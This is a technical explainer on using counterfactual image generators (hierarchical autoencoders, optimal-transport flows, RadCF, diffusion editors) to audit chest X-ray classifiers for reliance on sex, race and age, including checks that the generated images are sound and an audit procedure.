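Action changes sex to female and leaves age, race and effusion as they were. In prediction, the decoder runs again with the same z and the new attributes. It returns a new mean μ′ and a new spread σ′, and the new pixel is

x′ = μ′ + σ′ε

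The following values are invented, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Pixel | x | μ, σ as a man | ε | μ′, σ′ as a woman | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue over the lower lung | 130 | 118, 8 | 1.5 | 134, 10 | 149 |
| Pleural fluid | 196 | 200, 8 | −0.5 | 202, 8 | 198 |
| Lead letter marking the side | 250 | 30, 40 | 5.5 | 30, 40 | 250 |

The first pixel gets brighter because breast tissue absorbs X-rays. It is 1.5 standard deviations brighter than the decoder predicts, both in the original image of this man and in the counterfactual image of him as a woman. The fluid hardly changes. The decoder cannot predict the lead letter, so the noise term records it and the letter appears unchanged in the counterfactual.

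A drawback of pixel noise is that whatever the decoder fails to predict ends up in ε, which the formula copies into the new image. If the decoder draws male anatomy too vaguely, some of the man's original outline will remain in the picture of him as a woman.

The encoder returns a range of plausible values for z, so one X-ray has many possible counterfactuals. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues sampled 32 for each chest X-ray and mapped the pixels where they differed. An auditor can run the classifier on several counterfactuals of the same X-ray to see whether a change in diagnosis depends on which one was sampled.

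### From deep structural causal models to hierarchical autoencoders

This way of splitting the noise comes from *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* by Pawlowski, Coelho de Castro and Glocker (2020). In a deep structural causal model, a neural network learns each equation of the causal model from data. For age and other simple attributes, the network is an invertible function. For the image, it is a variational autoencoder, the pairing of encoder and decoder described above. Training maximises

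log p(x | z, attributes) − β × KL(q(z | x, attributes) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder gives the real image a high probability. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution for z, q, gets further from p(z), a distribution that is the same for all patients. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing more in z than the decoder needs. The weight β is usually 1.

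The 2020 design used small networks and low-resolution images. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, it also fixed the spread close to zero, which left almost no range in z and made the model's random samples poor. In 2023 they replaced it with a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which divides z into many layers. The first layers describe the image as a whole and the later ones describe it on finer and finer grids, up to 96 by 96. Each layer adds its contribution to a running sum h:

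hᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ + f(zᵢ, attributes)

The attributes therefore influence the image at every scale, from the width of the chest to the edge of a rib. The MIMIC-CXR version has 38 such layers and about 17 million weights. The researchers trained it on data from 62,336 patients.

There is no true counterfactual image of a patient to check against, so the researchers first compared the designs on handwritten digits that followed rules they had written themselves. They changed the digit in each image while keeping the handwriting the same. A separate classifier recognised the new digit in 83 percent of the 2020 design's images and 99.5 percent of the hierarchical design's. Tripling β raised the 2020 design's score to 98 percent, so part of its problem was that z stored too much information.

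### Direct, indirect and total effects

In the model described so far, z is noise and does not depend on the attributes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also built a variant in which the distribution of z depends on the attributes. Sex, for example, can then change the image both directly, through the decoder, and indirectly, by changing z. They call this variant the latent mediator model because z is latent, meaning unobserved, and a variable that carries an indirect effect is called a mediator.

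With a fixed p(z), several values of z may explain an image equally well, and abduction may pick the wrong one. One reason for using the variant is that it narrows the choice by letting the distribution of z depend on known attributes.

To compute a counterfactual, the model infers the patient's z, recovers the noise that produced it, and uses that noise to compute the value z′ that the patient would have had with the new attributes. The researchers blend this with the original z to preserve the patient's identity. If g(a, z) is the generated image for attributes a, and a′ are the new attributes, then

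direct effect = g(a′, z) − g(a, z)

indirect effect = g(a, z′) − g(a, z)

total effect = g(a′, z′) − g(a, z)

If the decoder draws breast tissue and z encodes chest width, the direct effect of changing a man's sex to female is to add breast tissue without changing the chest's width. The indirect effect narrows the chest, and the total effect does both. On the digits, images with the total effect generally showed the new attribute more faithfully but differed more from the original handwriting.

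An audit of everything that sex changes in an X-ray would need the total effect. An auditor can't assume that the direct effect is the effect of one anatomical route, because the model learns what z contains entirely through training, and no label ties z to a part of the body. For the chest X-rays, the researchers used the simpler model, in which z is noise and an attribute acts only through the decoder.

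### Why a generator can ignore the attribute

During ordinary training, the decoder always receives z and attributes from the same patient. If z shows that the patient is a man, the decoder can generate a male chest X-ray without using the sex input, and the training objective hardly penalises this. The problem appears only when an auditor combines a man's z with the input "female". The decoder may then rely on z and return the man's X-ray almost unchanged.

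De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that this can happen even in a generator that responds properly to attributes when it creates images of new patients from random noise. Convincing images of women generated from noise therefore do not show that the generator can make a man's X-ray look like a woman's.

A larger β helps because it leaves less room in z for information that the attributes already supply. In the latent mediator model, the researchers also randomly disconnected one of the attributes' two routes during training, so that the network had to learn to use each one. This raised the accuracy for changed digits from 81 to 99 percent when only the direct effect applied.

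For the chest X-rays they used a further stage, counterfactual training. They first trained the generator and, separately, a predictor for each attribute that estimates its value from the image. They then took real X-rays, drew new attribute values at random, generated the counterfactual images and gave them to the predictors. With the predictors frozen, they adjusted the generator to

minimise −Σ log q(new value | new image), subject to F ≤ c

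Here q is the probability that a predictor assigns to the new value. F is the generator's original training penalty on real images, and c is its average before this stage began. The constraint is meant to stop the generator from raising q in ways that make it worse at reproducing real X-rays.

The table shows how well the predictors recognised each attribute after the researchers had changed it in MIMIC-CXR images.

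| Attribute changed | Before counterfactual training | After | Same predictor on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Race (AUC) | 0.584 | 0.867 | 0.750 |
| Effusion (AUC) | 0.724 | 0.982 | 0.942 |
| Age (average error, years) | 10.1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The AUC rose by 0.283 for race and 0.258 for effusion. A generator that returned every X-ray unchanged would score 0.5 because the new values are random, and the untrained generator scored close to that for race. If the predictor's scores follow bell curves of equal width, changing a patient's race shifted the scores by only about a third of the difference between real groups.

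An audit for race at that stage would have compared images that showed nearly the same racial features. Even a classifier that relied heavily on race would have given almost the same output for both, so the auditor would have reported a low flip rate. A low flip rate is weak evidence that a classifier ignores an attribute unless the auditor has shown that the attribute changed in the images.

The figures after training need caution because the same predictors guided the training and scored the results. The race predictor identified the assigned race in generated images (0.867) better than the true race in real ones (0.750). The generator may have exaggerated the signs of race, or it may have produced patterns that affect this predictor but have little to do with how patients differ. Exaggerated signs would make an audit overstate a classifier's reliance on race, while unrelated patterns could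 make it overstate or understate that reliance.

Counterfactual training works when tested with independent classifiers, but less well than developers' own classifiers suggest. Xing and colleagues trained a similar autoencoder on the NIH images and set effusion to its opposite value. After counterfactual training, the change succeeded in 99 percent of images according to their own classifiers, but in 63 to 77 percent according to six public ones. Without counterfactual training, the same six classifiers detected a change in 26 to 44 percent of images for one version of the autoencoder and in 1 to 2 percent for another.

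### Flow matching and the conditions for a unique answer

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, published in October 2025, replaces the autoencoder with a flow, a network that turns noise into an image by many small steps. Training takes a noise image u, which looks like television static, and a real X-ray x, and mixes them in a random proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)u + tx

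The network sees the mixture, t and the patient's attributes, and learns to predict x − u, the direction from the static to the X-ray. This method is called flow matching. After training, the predicted direction v acts as a velocity. Abduction starts at the X-ray and follows the velocity backwards at the true attributes. Prediction starts at the resulting noise and follows the velocity forwards at the new ones:

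u = x − ∫₀¹ v(xₜ, t, true attributes) dt

x′ = u + ∫₀¹ v(xₜ, t, new attributes) dt

Every image corresponds to exactly one noise image, so there is no separate pixel noise and no range of values to sample. If the attributes stay the same, the path returns to the original X-ray, apart from rounding in the steps.

A reversible path does not make the counterfactual unique. In the first section, reversing the sign of the noise for women gave the same data but a different counterfactual for an individual man. Images allow many more such changes, because their noise has thousands of dimensions and rotating it leaves its bell-shaped distribution the same. A generator that rotates the noise for women but not for men still produces the right population of women's X-rays, but it matches each man with a different woman than it would without the rotation.

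The paper removes this freedom with optimal transport. It selects the map from noise to images that has the smallest average squared distance between each noise image and its X-ray. Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that only one such map exists. The map also preserves order in a general sense. If lung height were the only measurement, a man whose lungs are taller than those of 80 percent of men would become a woman whose lungs are taller than those of 80 percent of women.

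The paper's proof that the counterfactual is unique requires four main conditions:

- The noise is independent of the attributes, so no unmeasured variable affects both the attributes and the image.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the image, and its distribution is fixed in advance.
- For each combination of attributes, the possible images fill a bounded region without gaps or dents, and none of them has zero probability density.
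- The trained flow is the true optimal transport map.

The first condition is the untestable assumption from the previous section. The third is doubtful for X-rays, because a region without dents contains the average of any two of its images, and the average of two patients' X-rays shows two overlapping rib cages. The paper suggests adding slight noise to the data to smooth the distribution.

Even if all four conditions hold, the theorem shows only that one order-preserving answer exists. It does not show that human bodies preserve this order, or that squared distance between pixels has any biological meaning. According to the paper, whether the requirement is appropriate depends on the context.

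The fourth condition is hard to meet because nobody can compute the optimal map for tens of thousands of X-rays at once. The researchers approximate it by pairing noise and images within small batches. If a batch includes both men and women, noise that happens to look slightly more like a male chest gets paired with a man's X-ray, and the noise then contains information about sex. To prevent this, they fill each batch with patients of the same sex, race and disease status and of nearly the same age.

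They tested the correction on points from ellipses, where the true counterfactual is known. The average error was 47 percent with mixed batches, 0.8 percent with matched batches, and 2.3 percent for an ordinary flow without optimal transport. Using optimal transport with mixed batches was therefore much worse than not using it at all.

For chest X-rays, the researchers used the same MIMIC-CXR patients and causal graph as in 2023. Their network has 22 million weights, fits on one graphics processor and needed no counterfactual training. When the network changed race, a predictor's AUC for race differed by only 0.05 percentage points from its AUC of 95.3 percent on real images. The same comparison gave differences of 0.2 points for sex and 2.3 points for effusion. When the network changed age, the error in predicted age was 0.8 years larger than on real images, compared with 0.4 years for the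 2023 autoencoder.

The race results for the flow and the 2023 images may not be comparable. The paper reports a difference of 8.6 points for the 2023 images, which would make the flow far better. But this figure compares the old score of 0.867 with the new predictor's 0.953 on real images, while the 2023 paper reports an AUC of 0.750 on real images for its own predictor. An advantage of the flow that is easier to defend is that it changed race without a stage that rewards it when a predictor assigns the intended race.

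Optimal transport gave better results than an ordinary flow when race changed, but worse results when disease changed. The researchers suspect that the noise is not fully independent of the attributes in these data, or that batches of 64 images are too small for a good approximation.

### Adapting a pretrained model

Both MIMIC-CXR generators were trained on images from tens of thousands of patients with recorded attributes. Few hospitals have data on that many patients, and a generator trained on another hospital's images may reproduce the effects of that hospital's equipment as well as the characteristics of its patients. RadCF, which Xing and colleagues published in September 2026, starts with a model already trained on X-rays and then trains it on the attributes.

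RadCF is also a flow, but it works on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder reduces a 256 by 256 X-ray to a smaller grid of numbers, the flow runs backwards and forwards on that grid, and the autoencoder turns the result into an image. This makes higher resolutions practical, but any detail the autoencoder discards cannot be recovered, and the uniqueness theorem no longer covers the finished image.

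The researchers first trained the model on 223,414 CheXpert images without using the attributes. To adapt it to the NIH collection, they left each large table of weights W unchanged and added a small correction BA, where A and B are thin tables with far fewer entries. The corrections have 24 million weights, compared with 766 million in the model trained from scratch. Because NIH images come from different machines, the researchers also retrained the autoencoder's 84 million weights. This halved its reconstruction error on NIH images but made no difference when the new images came from CheXpert.

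The attributes are view, sex, age and effusion. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images in which a classifier detected the intended change.

| NIH images used for training | View: adapted / from scratch | Sex: adapted / from scratch | Effusion: adapted / from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 1,000) | 92% / 85% | 68% / 62% | 56% / 52% |
| 5% (about 5,000) | 99% / 68% | 91% / 56% | 57% / 52% |
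| 10% (about 10,000) | 99% / 96% | 81% / 87% | 43% / 74% |
| 100% (about 100,000) | 100% / 100% | 87% / 95% | 56% / 63% |

Xing and colleagues emphasise that the adapted model needed only 5 percent of the data to match the full-data result for view, but this comparison favours adaptation. At 10 percent, training from scratch already did better for sex and effusion. The results are also inconsistent, as the model trained from scratch did worse with 5,000 images than with 1,000 for both view and sex. The published margins of error account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Adaptation looks worthwhile with up to about 5,000 labelled images, but its advantage beyond that is uncertain.

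The same method can add an attribute the original model lacked. On the Brazilian BRAX collection, Xing and colleagues used 11,636 training images to add the presence of tubes and other devices as an attribute. The change succeeded in 73 percent of cases. In principle, an auditor could add race this way where hospitals record it, but the researchers did not test this.

### Editors without a causal graph

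Many other programs can alter an X-ray, most commonly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, guided by a written description. A user can type "large left pleural effusion" and receive an edited image without providing labels or a graph, or training a model.

A text prompt specifies the change an auditor wants but doesn't keep the rest of the image fixed. Xing and colleagues used SDXL, a general-purpose text-to-image model, to add or remove an effusion in 1,000 NIH images, and it succeeded in 78 percent of cases. But a classifier detected the original sex in only 68 percent of the new images and the original view in 75 percent, and the apparent age was off by 15 years on average. If a diagnosis changed on such an image, the auditor could not attribute the change to the effusion.

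RadEdit, a diffusion model for radiology, limits unintended changes with a mask, an outline of the area it may alter. It preserved sex in 97 percent of the images and view in over 99 percent, but changed the effusion in only 57 percent. Masks suit local findings and are useful for testing whether a classifier responds to the disease itself, because the rest of the X-ray stays the same. They cannot help with changing sex, age or view, which affect the whole image.

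Xing and colleagues also replaced RadEdit's text input with one input for each attribute, which made the edits more selective. Without a mask, the modified model changed effusion in 68 percent of images and preserved sex in 98 percent. When they tried to change sex, it succeeded in only 55 percent, so separate inputs did not ensure that the model used every input.

Liang and colleagues moved images between race groups with a method from another family of editors, those built on generative adversarial networks such as StyleGAN. These networks learn to turn a list of random numbers into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They have no built-in encoder, so the user has to search for the numbers that reproduce a given patient's X-ray, and the closest match may look like a different patient's.

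Because such edits mix race with age and disease, they are better for exploring a dataset than for auditing a classifier. If they show, for instance, that the hospital imaged two groups differently, the auditor can add the relevant variable to the graph.

### Choosing a generator

| | Hierarchical autoencoder | Flow with optimal transport | RadCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* | Xing and colleagues |
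| Attributes in the published version | age, sex, race, effusion | age, sex, race, effusion | age, sex, view, effusion |
| Image size in pixels | 192 × 192 | 192 × 192 | 256 × 256 |
| Training data with attributes | 62,336 patients | 62,336 patients | from about 5,000 images, after pretraining |
| Counterfactual training | needed | not needed | not used |
| Several counterfactuals per patient | yes | no | no |

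The choice of design depends first on which attribute the auditor wants to test. Only the first two designs have published results for race, and both sets of results come from MIMIC-CXR. For sex or age, adapting a pretrained model is more realistic at a hospital with a few thousand labelled X-rays. The auditor needs access to such a model, since the original training of RadCF took 400,000 steps on four high-end graphics processors.

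With tens of thousands of labelled patients, the flow is a good default because it needs no counterfactual training and reproduces the original image closely. Small groups can make its matched batches hard to fill, because each batch of 64 must share the same sex, race, disease status and approximate age, and a dataset may not contain 64 young Black women with an effusion. The auditor can then use wider age bands, which made little difference in the paper's tests, or an ordinary flow without optimal transport, though the uniqueness argument then no longer applies. The autoencoder is useful when the auditor wants to know how much the result varies between plausible counterfactuals of the same patient.

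The resolution the generator needs depends on the finding and on the classifier under audit. A moderate effusion covers a large part of the lower lung and is visible at 192 by 192 pixels, whereas a small nodule may disappear. If the classifier normally takes larger images, the auditor has to enlarge the generated ones, and the resulting blur may change the classifier's output. Reducing the original X-rays to the generator's resolution and enlarging them the same way makes the comparison fairer, provided the classifier still performs well on them.

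An auditor with enough resources should train two generators of different designs on data from the same patients. If the diagnosis changes on both sets of images, the cause is less likely to be a flaw specific to one generator, although both may share an error in the graph or the labels.

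## Checking the generated images before using them

A classifier may change its diagnosis on a generated image because it relies on the altered attribute, or because the generator altered something else. No true counterfactual X-ray exists for comparison, so the auditor has to test the images indirectly. The standard tests check for properties that every correct causal model has.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

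Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, treat the whole generator as a function f(x, a, a′). It takes an image x, the patient's attributes a and the new attributes a′, and returns the counterfactual image. An ideal generator satisfies

composition: f(x, a, a) = x

reversibility: f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x

effectiveness: A(f(x, a, a′)) = a′

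where A reads the attributes from an image.

To test composition, the auditor regenerates an image with its attributes unchanged, which is called a null intervention. To test reversibility, the auditor uses the generator to change an attribute and then change it back. Both tests measure the distance between the original image and the result, so a smaller distance is better. To test effectiveness, the auditor uses a trained predictor in place of A and computes its accuracy, AUC or, for age, average error.

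The equation for lung height in the first section, X = 22 + 3S + u, shows why a correct model has these properties. The man whose lungs were 27 cm high had u = 2, and his lungs would be 24 cm high if he were a woman. Recomputing his lung height with the same sex and noise gives 27 again. Inferring the noise from the woman's lung height gives 24 − 22 = 2, so changing the sex back also returns 27. Effectiveness holds because the intervention sets S to 0 by definition. Monteiro and colleagues take the general result from two 1998 theorems. David Galles and Judea Pearl proved that the three properties hold in every causal model, and Joseph Halpern proved that no other property is needed to define counterfactuals.

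The round trip for images also requires that only one value of the noise could have produced each image. If several could have, even a correct model may return a different image. Monteiro and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether real data meet this condition, so poor reversibility is weaker evidence of a fault than poor composition.

Every causal model has these properties, so passing the tests doesn't show which model is right. The alternative equation from the first section, X = 22 + 3S + (2S − 1)u, fits the same data but predicts that the man's lungs would be 20 cm high if he were a woman, which differs from the other model's prediction by 4 cm. It still returns 27 cm under a null intervention and after a round trip, and it passes all three tests perfectly.

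A generator built on a wrong causal graph can pass these checks too. In the earlier example about insurance, the generator adds fluid when it changes a patient with an effusion from White to Black, because the graph omits late arrival at hospital. It can remove the same fluid when it changes the patient back to White, and a yes-or-no effusion predictor would give the expected answer for every image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* warns against treating good scores as evidence of causal validity.

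A good score on one metric is weak evidence even of image quality. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, Monteiro and colleagues included two deliberately useless generators. One returned every image unchanged, so its composition and reversibility were perfect, but a predictor recognised the intended new digit in only 10.5 percent of its images, about the rate expected by chance. The other ignored the original image and drew a digit from random noise. It produced the right digit 97 percent of the time, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same network used properly. After ten null interventions in a row, the properly used network's error had risen to 17.4, so it had lost nearly all of the original handwriting. Repeating the null intervention is therefore an easy way to expose a small distortion.

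Keeping more of the original image can also make the change weaker. On photographs of faces, a hierarchical autoencoder that inferred all 42 layers of noise had a composition error of 3.7, and a predictor detected the intended smile or its absence with an F1 score of 0.85. Inferring only 8 layers raised the F1 score to 0.93 and the composition error to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that one generator can be judged better than another on these measures only if it scores better on all three.

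### Four generators on the same X-rays

Xing and colleagues compared four generators on held-out NIH images: the hierarchical autoencoder with counterfactual training, a diffusion model adapted from *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), the flow from *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, and their own RadCF. The table gives the results for changing the patient's sex. The two distances compare features that a pretrained network computes from each image and are 0 for identical images.

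| | Autoencoder | Diffusion | Flow | RadCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex changed as intended | 98.1% | 74.3% | 81.8% | 96.4% |
| Effusion reading kept | 66.5% | 85.4% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| View kept | 89.5% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Error in age (years) | 9.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Null intervention distance | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Round-trip distance | 0.135 | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.073 |

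The reliability of each row depends on how well its predictor works on real images. The sex predictor had an AUC of 0.995 and the view predictor 1.000, so those rows are reliable. The age predictor had an average error of 5.1 years on real images, so RadCF's 5.7 years means that apparent age hardly changed.

The effusion predictors were much weaker, with an AUC of 0.863 for posteroanterior images and 0.812 for anteroposterior ones. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, they would match the recorded labels in roughly 73 to 78 percent of cases. The flow's figure is higher, at 88.7 percent, so this row probably counts how often the predictor gave the same reading for the generated image as for the original, rather than how often it matched the label.

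Such a weak predictor scores many images near its threshold, where a slight alteration can change the reading. The autoencoder's 66.5 percent therefore does not mean that it added or removed fluid in a third of the images. Comparing the generators is more informative. With the same predictors, the reading changed for 33.5 percent of the autoencoder's images and 11.3 percent of the flow's. An auditor can estimate how many of these changes come from borderline images by counting how often the reading changes under a null intervention, which regenerates the image without changing any attribute.

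The flow preserves the effusion best but leaves 18 percent of patients looking like their original sex, so an audit could miss some of the effusion classifier's reliance on sex. The autoencoder almost always changes the apparent sex but also alters the signs of effusion. RadCF is a reasonable compromise, but it still changed 19 percent of the effusion readings, so if the hospital's own classifier changed its diagnosis on the same share of RadCF's images, the generator alone could be responsible.

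The autoencoder's results for age show how a failed change can look like a success. Its round-trip distance was 0.000, and it preserved the sex reading in 99 percent of images and the effusion reading in 96 percent. But the apparent age missed the target by 22.5 years on average, compared with 9.4 for RadCF. Most likely, the autoencoder barely changed the apparent age, like the generator that returned every digit unchanged.

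When Xing and colleagues changed effusion instead, the autoencoder almost always succeeded, according to their own predictors, but it also changed the predicted sex in 23 percent of images. RadCF succeeded in 66 percent of images and changed the predicted sex in 3 percent.

The six public classifiers had AUCs of 0.756 to 0.864 on real images. They again detected fewer changes than the researchers' own predictors, only 32 to 47 percent for RadCF. But all six ranked the generators almost identically, so the scores are more useful for choosing a generator than for estimating how many images are correct. For sex, age and view, the researchers had only one additional predictor, so the rankings for these attributes are less certain.

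### Attribute amplification

A generator can also exaggerate attributes that were meant to stay unchanged. Xia et al. found this in the hierarchical autoencoder trained on MIMIC-CXR and called it attribute amplification. When the autoencoder changed the sex in a healthy man's X-ray to female, the new image could look healthier than the original.

Counterfactual training causes this because it rewards the generator when predictors recognise the intended attributes in its images. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the predictor gives the original X-ray an effusion probability of 0.65. When the generator changes the patient's race, the effusion should stay the same, but training uses the recorded hard label of 1 as the target. With the penalty from the first section, a new image with a probability of 0.65 receives a penalty of 0.43, while one with 0.95 receives only 0.05. The generator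 can therefore lower the penalty by adding fluid. For a healthy patient the label is 0, so it can lower the penalty by removing anything that faintly resembles fluid.

Xia et al. replaced the hard labels of unchanged attributes with soft labels, which are the probabilities that the predictor gives the original image. For the patient above, the target becomes 0.65, so the penalty is lowest when the predictor also gives the new image 0.65, and it rises to 1.08 if the predictor gives it 0.95. The attribute that the generator is meant to change keeps its hard label.

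The table gives the predictors' AUC, in percent, on MIMIC-CXR images after a change of sex.

| Attribute predicted | Real images | No counterfactual training | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.6 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Effusion | 94.2 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 94.5 |
| Race | 93.8 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 93.3 |

With hard labels, changes meant to affect only sex raised the AUC for effusion 3.6 points above its value on real images. Soft labels cut the rise to 0.3 points and were just as effective for changing sex. Changing effusion raised the AUC for race by 3.5 points with hard labels and not at all with soft ones.

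Even with soft labels, the generator exaggerates the attribute it changes. When it changed race, the AUC for race was still 98.7, well above the 93.8 for real images.

Xia et al. also ran the test in reverse by training predictors on generated images and testing them on real ones. A sex predictor trained on hard-label images in which the patient's sex had been changed reached an AUC of only 79.6 on real X-rays. A predictor trained on real X-rays had recognised the sex in the same kind of generated image almost perfectly (99.8). The generated images evidently contained signals that this predictor could recognise but that poorly represented how sex appears in real X-rays. Soft labels raised the result to 90.0, still far below the 99.6 from training on real images. For race, soft labels made almost no difference (81.2 against 81.6 with hard labels).

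Amplification can make an audit understate or overstate a classifier's response to sex. It moves the signs of disease towards the recorded label. If the classifier was right about the original image, it becomes more certain, and its diagnosis is less likely to change. If it was wrong, it may now give the right diagnosis, and the auditor would count that change as a response to sex. If most changed diagnoses go from wrong to right, the auditor should suspect that the generator caused them.

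A generator trained without predictors avoids this cause. When the flow in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* changed the patient's sex in MIMIC-CXR images, the AUC for effusion differed from its value on real images by 0.02 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 2023 autoencoder. But an equal AUC does not show that each patient's disease stayed the same, because gains and losses can cancel out. Auditors should also compare the predictor's score for each patient before and after the change.

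### Predictors that share the audited model's shortcuts

Most of these checks use one neural network to judge images that the auditor will use to test another. If both learned from similar X-rays and labels, they may have learned the same shortcuts.

Suppose the audited classifier and the effusion predictor both treat female anatomy as a sign of effusion. If a perfect generator makes a man's X-ray look female without changing the fluid, the predictor's score still rises, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the generator added fluid. If the auditor then discards the generator, the audit loses images that would reveal the classifier's bias.

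If the predictor used to train the generator relies on sex in the same way as the audited classifier, the generated images can hide the bias altogether. Soft labels reward the generator for keeping the predictor's score constant when it changes the patient's sex. If female anatomy raises the score, the generator can offset this by making the fluid fainter. The audited classifier then gives the same output as before and appears not to rely on sex.

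Monteiro and colleagues measured how much biased training data can harm a predictor. They trained digit and colour predictors on images in which colour almost always indicated the digit, then tested them on images without that link. Digit accuracy was 90.7 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for predictors trained on unbiased data. Resampling the biased training images to break the link raised it to 96.7 percent. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, which again suggests that predictors are more reliable for comparing generators than for certifying one.

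Xing and colleagues took a similar precaution with X-rays by training separate effusion predictors for each view, so that neither could rely on the view. An auditor can do the same for sex by training the predictor on data in which effusion is equally common in men and women. A predictor trained at another hospital also helps, but only if the shortcut is specific to the first hospital. The six public classifiers would not reveal an error that appears in radiologists' reports everywhere.

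A similar problem arises when the same generator makes images for both training and testing a classifier. The classifier might pass the test only because it has learned to recognise that generator's alterations. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues added generated images to a classifier's training data to reduce its reliance on the view. To avoid this problem, they tested the classifier with images from a different version of RadCF.

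As a control that did not use a generator, they also flipped, slightly distorted or recoloured the original X-rays and counted how often the diagnosis changed. Across classifiers trained to rely increasingly on the view, this rate stayed flat while the rate on view-changed images rose, so sensitivity to any small alteration could not explain the rise.

### Artefacts, radiologists and measurements

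Generators can leave faint patterns that no attribute predictor would reveal but that might affect a classifier's output. *AI alignment in medical imaging* tested for such artefacts by training a network to tell real X-rays from generated ones. For each pair of race groups, the researchers used 2,500 real images of the target group and 2,500 images generated from the other group's X-rays, and held out a tenth of the images for testing. They included only healthy patients so that the network could not use differences in disease to identify the generated images.

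The network's AUC was 0.51 to 0.52, about chance, when the generator left race unchanged, and 0.54 to 0.58 when it changed race. With 500 test images, chance alone can move the AUC by about 0.05 in either direction, so the highest values point to a weak but real difference. The researchers attribute this difference to traces of the original race rather than to artefacts. The test can't show which is responsible, and a larger training set might make either easier to detect. Because the patients were healthy, the test doesn't show what the generator does to an effusion. An auditor of an effusion classifier should repeat the test with patients who have an effusion.

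The researchers checked separately whether the converted images still showed signs of the original race. A classifier trained on real images separated the race groups with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. When they replaced one group's real images with images converted from the other group, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59. A value just above 0.5 means that the converted images look slightly less typical of the new group than real ones do. If the conversion had exaggerated the new group's features, the AUC would have fallen below 0.5.

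*AI alignment in medical imaging* warns that faults in the generator can lead its test to reject a fair model or accept an unfair one, and advises auditors to have radiologists examine the images. A radiologist can judge best whether an effusion stayed the same. The auditor can show original and generated images separately, in random order and without the patient's details, and ask for the presence, side and size of any effusion. The auditor should also include pairs of an original and its null intervention, to measure how often radiologists disagree with their own earlier readings. If the effusion stays the same in all 100 pairs, the true rate of change is probably below 3 percent, and 300 pairs lower that limit to 1 percent. Radiologists can't check a change of race this way, because they generally can't identify race from an X-ray.

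An auditor can check the images without disease labels by using a segmentation network, which outlines organs, to measure the area of the lungs and the width of the heart relative to the chest. After a change from male to female, these measurements should resemble those of real women of similar age, and a null intervention should leave them unchanged. The outlines are less reliable where fluid hides the lower edge of the lung, so they are better for checking anatomy than for measuring an effusion.

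### Faults, their effects and acceptance checks

The auditor should run each check separately for every patient group and direction of change, because an average would hide differences between them. A generator may change men's X-rays to look like women's more convincingly than the reverse, or fail on groups with few training images.

The required precision depends on the size of the effect the audit is meant to detect. A generator that by itself changes 5 percent of diagnoses can't be used to detect a flip rate of 5 percent. The numerical limits below are suggestions for an audit meant to detect effects of about that size, not established standards.

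| Fault in the images | Effect on the verdict | Accept the images if |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute hardly changes | A biased model looks fair | An independent predictor's AUC for the new attribute is no more than 2 points below its AUC on real images |
| The attribute changes too much | Reliance looks stronger than it is | The predictor's scores are no more extreme than for real patients of that group, and a predictor trained on the generated images also works on real ones |
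| The change leaks into the disease | A fair model looks biased | The disease reading changes at most 1 percentage point more often than under a null intervention, and radiologists see the same disease |
| The generator amplifies the disease | Reliance looks stronger or weaker than it is | The disease AUC is within 1 point of its value on real images, and patients' scores do not move towards their labels |
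| The generator alters images even when no attribute changes | A fair model looks biased | The audited classifier changes its diagnosis on at most 1 percent of null interventions |
| Generated images contain artefacts | A fair model looks biased | A network trained to recognise generated images has an AUC below 0.55, both with and without disease |
| The generator weakens the disease to satisfy a biased predictor | A biased model looks fair | Radiologists see the same amount of disease, and a predictor trained on balanced data agrees |
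| The graph omits a common cause | A biased model looks fair, or a fair one biased | No test of the images is sufficient; the auditor has to defend the graph and repeat the audit with plausible alternatives |

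## Running the audit and computing the measures

After accepting the generated images, an auditor can run the classifier on them and compare its outputs patient by patient. Before seeing any output, the auditor should record the earlier choices that affect the result.

### The procedure

A complete audit has six steps.

1. Freeze the classifier, the way it prepares images and the decision threshold.
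2. Select test patients whose images did not train the classifier, the generator or the attribute predictors.
3. Choose the new attribute values and the weight of each.
4. Decide which other variables to hold fixed.
5. For each patient, generate a null image, with the attributes unchanged, and one or more images for each new value.
6. Run the classifier on every image and compare the outputs within each patient.

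The audit should use the same threshold as the hospital. Generated images can be smoother than real ones, which may lower all of a classifier's scores, but adjusting the threshold to compensate would mean auditing a different model. The null images already account for any such drop in scores.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) split the PadChest data by patient and excluded the test patients from the training data for both the generator and the classifiers. A generator trained on the test images may reproduce them unusually well, and the null images would then understate its errors.

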